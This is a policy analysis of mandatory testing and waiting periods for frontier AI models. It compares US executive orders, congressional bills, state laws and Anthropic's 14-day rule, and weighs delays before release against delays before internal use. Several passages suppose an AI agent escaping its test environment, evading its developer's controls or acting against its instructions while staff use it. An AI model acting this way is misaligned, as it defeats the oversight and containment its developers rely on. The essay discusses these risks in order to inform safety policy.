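In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary arrangement. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. A draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company can offer three days or none without breaking any rule.

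On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for an initial 60 to 90 days, companies should not be allowed to use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Anna Wang has proposed a wait of 10 to 90 days before internal use.

| Rule or proposal | Period | What has to wait | Does it bind? |
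|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most external evaluations | Release in the EU | Only companies that sign |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Sharing with other trusted partners | No |
| Senate bill of 2026 | 45 days' access | Release | No: opponents blocked it in September |
| American AI Security Act | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release, including after substantial changes | It would, but it is still in committee |
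| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Research to make later models more capable | Only Anthropic, by its own choice |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | The same kind of research | It would, if Congress passed it |
| Wang's proposal | 10 to 90 days | Internal use | No |

The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but in practice the government seems to have gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, companies are waiting for permission from officials who apply a classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and face no legal deadline.

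Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a minimum testing period. State laws rely on disclosure instead. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, explain how far outside evaluators took part, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two acts with an Illinois law as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

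California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit how far companies use AI to build its successors.

### The three bills in Congress

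According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Based on their description, the bills make release depend on tests and official decisions but don't require a set number of days.

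| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests | What a model must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard, though the government could block a dangerous model |

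SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading model would change about 11 times in those 18 months.

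FRONTIER has changed since July, when Trahan introduced it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That version would also have stopped states from adding certain obligations. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline kept state laws that give the public more protection. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

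The bills' chances depend heavily on Trump. From January 2027 Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. In September Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

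### The case for a fixed minimum

A minimum period would remove the reward for cutting tests short. Suppose two rival companies each plan to test for 20 days. If one stops after five, it gets 15 days of sales without competition, but if both do, neither gains an advantage and customers get two poorly tested models. Each company may prefer that both test for 20 days but not trust the other to do so. A law that binds both solves this problem even if nobody knows the ideal length of a test.

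A minimum testing period would also prevent testing from being shortened to meet the launch date. In the 40-week project described earlier, a legal guarantee of ten weeks' testing would have delayed the launch by 4.5 weeks instead of cutting the tests by that much. Managers would know this from the beginning, so they would have a reason to plan for delays or start the final training run earlier.

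Guaranteed time also helps with problems that nobody planned to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery. If OpenAI's testers had finished their planned work on day 12 of a compulsory 20-day testing period, they could have spent the other eight days following up their doubts, and a manager would have gained nothing by telling them to stop.

Finally, a date is much easier to check than a claim about safety. A developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model's files when testing starts, and the regulator could later compare it with that of the released version. Without a check like this, outsiders have to take the company's word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's 14-day rule. Anthropic decides when a model is finished and which work is exempt as safety research.

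The law would have to specify when the period starts, because evaluators often begin before the final version is ready. If a 20-day period starts with the first checkpoint, a developer could hand over the final version on day 19 and still comply. If the period restarts after every change, a developer that finds a fault on day 18 has a reason not to repair it, because it could release the faulty model two days later but would have to wait another 20 days after a repair. A compromise would be a full period for the near-final version and a shorter one, perhaps five days, after a limited correction. Someone independent would then have to decide which corrections are limited.

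### The case against a fixed minimum

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much evidence testing produces. A 30-day minimum would accept a test in which one evaluator works for 30 days, but reject one in which 20 evaluators do 100 days of work in five days. It would also accept a model that nobody tested during the 30 days. Aviation avoids this problem by requiring flight hours. A similar rule for AI would count the days evaluators spend working with a near-final model and specify what access they must have.

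Even compulsory tests may change little if nobody has to act on the results. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that required tests would have any consequences. He has the same worry about risk reports, which a company could write to satisfy the law without revealing much.

A minimum period also requires enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for government testing before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and each model takes one team four weeks to test. That makes 30 models a year and 120 team-weeks of work. Three teams could test them all if the releases were evenly spaced,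 but if all five developers finished in the same month, the government would need five teams.

If testers fall behind, the default rule determines whether a company can release its model. Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review each model for up to 60 days, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but an overworked agency could let a model through without testing it properly. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a shortage of staff could instead hold up every release.

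Opponents also worry about competitors that the law doesn't cover. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead. If the wait applied to every new model, the losses might add up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the total delay if every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. In the group's model, the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the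 model covers events that have never happened. If the medians are roughly right, the total delay is less than 90 days multiplied by the number of AI models, but it could still use up most of a six-month lead.

The losses also depend on which step has to wait. A ban on using a new model for research slows the company's progress directly, while a delayed release mainly costs it sales. Amodei responds to the argument about China by saying that America has other ways to slow its rivals, such as tighter controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks that very low risk would require many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China.

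Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that such laws put too much trust in the regulator. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies, which can afford plenty of lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out.

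The second complaint is weaker against rules with high thresholds. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations in training and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up below those thresholds would have no waiting period. However, a challenger that had just crossed them would face the same delay as Google and have far less money to survive it.

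Users also lose from waiting, because defenders can't use a model that can find software weaknesses until they get access to it. Suppose a rival's equally capable model will reach attackers in 26 weeks. Defenders who get the first model immediately have 26 weeks to make repairs, while those who wait 90 days have about 13. The company in the earlier example would need ten of those weeks to check its 500 possible weaknesses. Giving defenders the model during the waiting period would avoid most of this loss. Executive Order 14409 works less well here because other trusted partners get access only after the government's 30 days.

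### Conditions in place of a calendar

The alternative to a minimum period is to let a developer release a model as soon as there is evidence that it meets certain conditions, however long that takes. This would allow for the different amounts of testing that models need. A few days might be enough for a model that adds little to its predecessor's abilities, while even 20 days might not have been enough for the new experiments that Apollo needed for Opus 4.6. Companies would also have a reason to test efficiently, since they could release sooner if they hired more testers or prepared their tests early.

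A fixed period, by contrast, tends to become the normal period. Once a company has waited the 20 days the law requires, its managers can say they have complied, and the safety team may find it harder to ask for 30.

But someone has to choose the conditions, and it matters a great deal who has to prove what. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic gave members of Congress in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

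Suppose evaluators finish testing a model and don't know whether it is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have no grounds to block it, so the company could release it. If the law required approval first, as MONITOR would, the company would presumably have to wait for better evidence. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the company's proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

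In his November essay, Amodei went further than this draft. He wanted the government to be able to block internal deployment and training as well as commercial release, through a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, since officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

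A minimum testing period can be combined with release conditions. The conditions determine whether a company may release the model, and the minimum stops its managers from demanding results within days. The period can then be fairly short, because it only has to cover the work evaluators need to do for almost any new model. If evidence were still missing at the end, the company would have to wait longer. There must also be a default for inconclusive results, since otherwise a company could argue that inconclusive results after 20 days are good enough.

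### Why some people want the wait before internal use

METR argued in January 2025 that an AI model can cause harm as soon as it exists, even before the public gets it. Spies or criminals may steal it, someone inside the company may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims of its own while staff rely on it for important work. Testing just before public deployment comes too late for all of these risks. Testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy because most of the risk begins when customers use it.

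The Hugging Face break-in supports the last part of this argument because it began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that some proposed laws would not cover such a case. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down powerful AI systems, applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

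In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added that delaying only the public release would widen the gap between what a company has and what the public sees. Suppose a company finishes a new model every eight weeks, gives it to staff immediately and normally releases it four weeks later. The public gets each model before staff have its successor. If the law adds 90 days before release but doesn't delay internal use, the public will get the model about 17 weeks after it is finished, when staff will already be using its second successor.

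Because of this gap, outsiders would be arguing about the risks of a model that the company had already replaced twice, and would have little idea what was coming. The company could also keep using its best models to speed up its research. According to WPXI, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Delaying release would not restrict this use of AI, and might even free computing power for research because fewer customers would be using the new model.

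Anthropic's 14-day rule and Amodei's proposal specifically target this process. The wait gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, 14 days for each would delay it by 84 days in total. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

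Lifland still considers this more useful than Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next model by six weeks. He estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The company's researchers can continue their other work during the postponement, whereas a waiting period would apply to every new model. Anthropic also used the postponement to free staff to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

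A ban on research use is also narrower than a ban on internal use. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff may still use the model for safety research, and the rule does not stop them from giving it tools or running it as an agent for other work. An agent that breaks out of its test environment does the same damage whether its task was to improve a future model or to check a security system. Wang's proposal to delay internal use would address more of this risk but burden the company more. Staff also find faults by using a model, so a long ban on internal use would remove one of the best sources of evidence before release.

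A longer test gives a badly contained agent more chances to escape, so a rule about internal use also has to require containment and monitoring to be in place before the minimum testing period begins.

### The reply from misuse

The best argument for requiring the testing period before public release is that release gives many more people access to the model, including some who want to do harm. Suppose one person in 10 million would seriously try to make a biological weapon with a model's help. A company with 5,000 employees has about a one in 2,000 chance of employing such a person. A service with 500 million users has about 50 of them. The company also knows who its employees are, can record what they do and can dismiss them. If it publishes the model's weights, it can't later withdraw access to them.

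On this view, the widening gap is worth accepting. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself for three months has time to build safeguards and help defenders, and the public is safer without it. Delaying internal use instead might even shorten the tests before release, because a company that had lost 90 days at the start would want to make up the time.

The argument weakens if the company can't protect its model. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and sell the model to all 50 people in the example. The argument also assumes that the main danger comes from people, and it hardly applies to a model that acts against its instructions while staff are using it. Delaying public release also doesn't stop a company from misusing its own model.

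### What evidence would decide

The two sides disagree about facts that companies could measure, although they publish few of the figures.

| Evidence | Would favour a wait before internal use | Would favour a wait before release |
|---|---|---|
| Where serious incidents start | In tests or staff use | With customers |
| Effect of a new model on the company's research | Much faster progress | Little change |
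| Time between first internal use and release | Long and growing | Short |
| Serious misuse in the first weeks after release | Rare, or no easier than with older models | New models let attackers do things they could not do before |
| Theft of unreleased models | Attackers succeed | Attackers fail |

As in aviation, incident counts mean little without usage figures. If staff run ten times as many agent tasks as customers, five incidents inside the company and one outside would mean that internal use had half as many incidents per task. Companies could also publish the date staff first used each model, which would let outsiders measure the time between internal use and release without learning trade secrets.

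Evidence about the length of the wait would be easier to collect. Evaluators could record the day they found each serious problem and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Suppose they found 40 serious problems across ten models, with 28 in the first week, eight in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. That would support a minimum of about three weeks, with more time for unusual models. If, after a month, they were still finding ten a week, 20 business days would be too short. The evaluators would have to keep developing new tests throughout, because a falling count might only mean that they had run out of ideas.

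Anthropic's experiment could provide some of this evidence. The company could publish what it learned about each model during the 14 days and whether any of it changed how staff used the model afterwards. It could also let METR check that nobody used the model early for capability research. METR would need to see the records of which models ran which research jobs.
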